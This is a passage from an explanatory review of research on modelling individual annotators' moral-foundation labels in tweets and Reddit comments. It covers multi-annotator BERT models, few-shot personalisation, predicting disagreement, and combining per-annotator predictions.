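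Purity improves the most. F1 rises from 0.335 to 0.600 for the virtue and from 0.398 to 0.619 for the vice. Ren and colleagues list the gain for the vice as 0.121 in their summary, but it should be 0.221. With that correction, the average gain for the two labels is 0.243, compared with 0.199 for authority.

They connect the large gains on authority, loyalty and purity with the lower agreement on those foundations, which they attribute to greater ambiguity. Authority and purity fit this explanation, but loyalty's average gain of 0.114 is close to care's 0.104. Authority and purity also started with the lowest scores, so they had more room to improve.

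Some improvement is built into the comparison. The ordinary BERT model gives one answer per tweet, so when two annotators disagree, it must get at least one of their labels wrong. A model that predicts each annotator's labels separately can get both right, even if it is no better at interpreting the tweet.

### Moral outlook or labelling habit?

Ren and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a learnable feature of the data, not annotation noise. Random slips can't produce a large gain on new tweets, so much of the disagreement must be systematic. But a misunderstanding can also be systematic. For example, if an annotator thought the vice codes applied to any tweet with an angry tone, a model could learn to predict her labels very well.

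The bias-only version seems to learn mostly how often each annotator uses each label. Ren and colleagues replaced the learned adjustments with a ratio, $P(c \mid j)/P(c)$, which compares how often annotator $j$ uses label $c$ with how often annotators use it overall. An annotator who chooses purity for 10% of tweets, when the overall rate is 5%, has a ratio of 2. The model did about as well with these ratios.

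Bayes' rule explains why this could work. If the tweets that one annotator labels as purity resemble those that the others label as purity, then

$$P(c \mid \text{tweet}, j) \propto P(c \mid \text{tweet}) \times \frac{P(c \mid j)}{P(c)}$$

Multiplying a probability by this ratio has the same effect as adding the ratio's logarithm to the score, so the ratio can replace $\mathbf{B}_j$. A researcher could calculate the ratio by counting labels, without training an annotator layer.

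Ren and colleagues still think the adjustments capture more than frequency. The learned adjustments and the ratios usually point in the same direction but differ in size, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.446, where 0 means identical distributions. But adjustments of different sizes can still lead to similar predictions, so this is weak evidence that the learned ones contain useful extra information. The researchers also point out that BERT trains together with the adjustments and may absorb some information about the annotators, which this check can't isolate.

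The frequency check applies to only about the first four points of the ten-point gain. The remaining six come from the linear version, which can learn habits tied to content. Some of those habits may reflect moral views, but others probably don't. For example, the annotator who seems to have used the authority label so freely on the hate-speech tweets would account for about 1,500 annotations, or 8% of the authority and subversion annotations in the corpus. The linear version could learn this habit from hate-speech vocabulary, which would raise its F1 on authority regardless of why the annotator used the label.

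Topic is another possible explanation, because some groups of MFTC annotators had no tweets in common. A model could learn an adjustment towards "absent" for someone who labelled mostly hate-speech tweets, few of which have moral content, even if she labelled every tweet as the others would have.

The groups may overlap more than they seem to, since Ren and colleagues' diagram leaves out any pair with fewer than 500 shared tweets. BERT can often recognise the topic from the tweet itself, which limits how much the annotator's identity adds. Giving the ordinary model the topic as an extra input would show how much of the gain remains.

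Annotators who read similar tweets provide better evidence. In one such group, annotators 5 and 6 both favoured the label "harm" and avoided its virtue counterpart, "care". They differed on fairness, where annotator 5 favoured "absent" and gave fewer virtue labels, while annotator 6 did the opposite. Neither topic nor a general readiness to mark texts is likely to explain that difference, but it could come from how each understood the guide's definition of fairness.

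The annotator types that Ren and colleagues propose also sound more like labelling styles than moral outlooks. The types are people who lean towards virtues or vices, people who use moral labels often, and people who use them cautiously. Testing whether the learned adjustments reflect moral outlook would require comparing them with the annotators' politics and questionnaire answers, which the researchers didn't have.

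Annotators' background information may not predict their individual labels well. Ren and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues, which found that models given annotators' demographic details often improve by learning each person's behaviour rather than group patterns.

### Learning from a few labels

The average MFTC annotator labelled about 5,600 tweets. Most annotation projects have far fewer labels per person, so a model has less data to learn from for each annotator.

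Trager and colleagues tried to personalise language models by putting 10, 20 or 30 of one MFRC annotator's labelled comments in the prompt and asking the model to predict that annotator's labels for other comments. They compared this with a prompt containing definitions from the coding manual. In the main text, they report "modest gains" from personalisation, especially for annotators who often differed from the majority, but in the appendix they call the study inconclusive.

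The appendix gives the more accurate description. Qwen3-30B's average F1 over six annotators was 0.29 with 30 examples and 0.28 with definitions. GPT-OSS-20B's was 0.28 with 20 examples and about 0.33 with definitions. But Qwen3-30B did clearly better with examples (0.62) than with definitions (0.44) on the Jaccard score, which divides the number of labels that the model and the annotator both chose by the number that either chose. Trager and colleagues warn, however, that scores calculated comment by comment may overstate performance because so few comments have moral labels.

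Neither result isolates the effect of personalisation, because examples also teach a model how to do the task in general. A better comparison would use the same comments with another annotator's labels. Thirty examples are also very few for rare foundations. If an annotator marks 2% of comments as purity, a random set of 30 has a 55% chance of containing no purity comments. The MFRC team also selected its main annotators partly for agreement, which probably left less individual variation to learn.

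These results don't contradict the much larger gains on the MFTC. Ren and colleagues adjusted a model's parameters using thousands of labels per person, while Trager and colleagues left the parameters unchanged.

A compromise is to train a shared model on many labels and then adapt it to each new annotator with a few. Ren and colleagues describe work by Golazizian and colleagues (2024) that combines multi-task learning with few-shot adaptation to reduce the cost of adding new perspectives. A few labels might be enough for a simple adaptation because the bias-only version in the equations above needs three numbers for each new annotator, compared with 771 in the linear version. But if a new annotator labels 50 tweets and chooses a purity label for 9% of them, the standard error of that rate is about four percentage points. Fifty labels could identify someone who uses purity very often, but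 would reveal little about which texts prompt the label.

Alvarez Nogales and Araque (2024) trained separate classifiers on subsets of annotators, then used a prompt to combine the classifiers' outputs. According to Ren and colleagues, predictions for different annotators varied substantially because each person had labelled too little. That variation is hard to interpret, since classifiers trained on small samples will differ even if the annotators agree.

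Grouping similar annotators gives each classifier more data. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how often they agree and models each cluster instead of each person. It reports better results than majority voting or individual models on several subjective tasks, with less computation. Clustering could preserve a view that several people share, such as labeling prayer as purity, while averaging out their individual mistakes. A view that only one annotator holds would still be lost. On the MFTC, researchers would also need enough tweets labeled by the same annotators to tell which ones agree.

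### Predicting where people will disagree

A model with separate predictions for each annotator can also estimate how divided the annotators will be. *Dealing with Disagreements* measures this by multiplying the predicted share of yes votes by the predicted share of no votes. The result is 0 when the predicted votes are unanimous and 0.25 when they split evenly. On the Gab posts, it averaged 0.049 when the multi-task model predicted the majority label correctly and 0.170 when the model didn't. A moderation system could use this measure to send posts with divided predictions to a human reviewer.

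Homayounirad and colleagues had much less success with this approach. They trained models on four annotators' labels for the values behind arguments, then predicted disagreement wherever the models' outputs for the four annotators differed. F1 was between 0.25 and 0.36, while random guessing scored 0.51. Models trained directly to predict disagreement scored between 0.65 and 0.80, but they had an advantage because the researchers could balance their training data by adding paraphrases of the rarer class.

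Turning probabilities into yes-or-no predictions may also hide disagreement. Suppose each of four annotators has an independent 30% chance of marking an argument with a certain value. The best prediction for each is "no", so the predictions are unanimous, but all four annotators would agree only about 25% of the time ($0.7^4 + 0.3^4$). Keeping the probabilities would avoid this mistake.

### When a system has to give one answer

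Many applications need a single label for each text, and a new tweet has no annotator number to give the model. Ren and colleagues therefore averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators and chose the most probable label. On merged labels, the bias-only version did about as well as an ordinary BERT model trained on them. The linear version did substantially worse, even though it was the best at predicting individual annotators' labels.

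Ren and colleagues attribute the drop to asking for predictions outside people's experience. If someone labelled only Hurricane Sandy tweets, the linear version has no data on how that person would label #MeToo tweets, but the average still includes a prediction for them. The average also covers all 23 annotators, while the merged label records only the votes of the few who read the tweet. If two of three readers chose purity and the other 20 annotators would not have, even a perfect model of all 23 would predict "absent" and be marked wrong. They call for better ways to combine the predictions. An obvious first test would be to average only the predictions for annotators who had worked on the same topic.

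Predicting each annotator's labels before merging them lets users decide whose predictions should count. *Dealing with Disagreements* suggests that an international platform could adjust one model to different value systems instead of training a new model for each culture. A social scientist could also use each annotator's predicted labels to calculate the share of tweets labeled purity, then report the range along with the average.

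But the model can only learn from the annotators in its training data. Hoover and colleagues counted 13 annotators for the MFTC, two of whom were conservative. If a researcher gave conservatives half the total weight, each of the two would count 5.5 times as much as each of the others, and either one's personal habits could be mistaken for a conservative reading. The MFRC's annotators were all undergraduates at one private university, so reweighting their labels cannot show how older readers or people without a university education would read the same comments. Few-shot adaptation could make it cheaper to add such readers, but researchers would still have to recruit them and decide how much weight to give each one.
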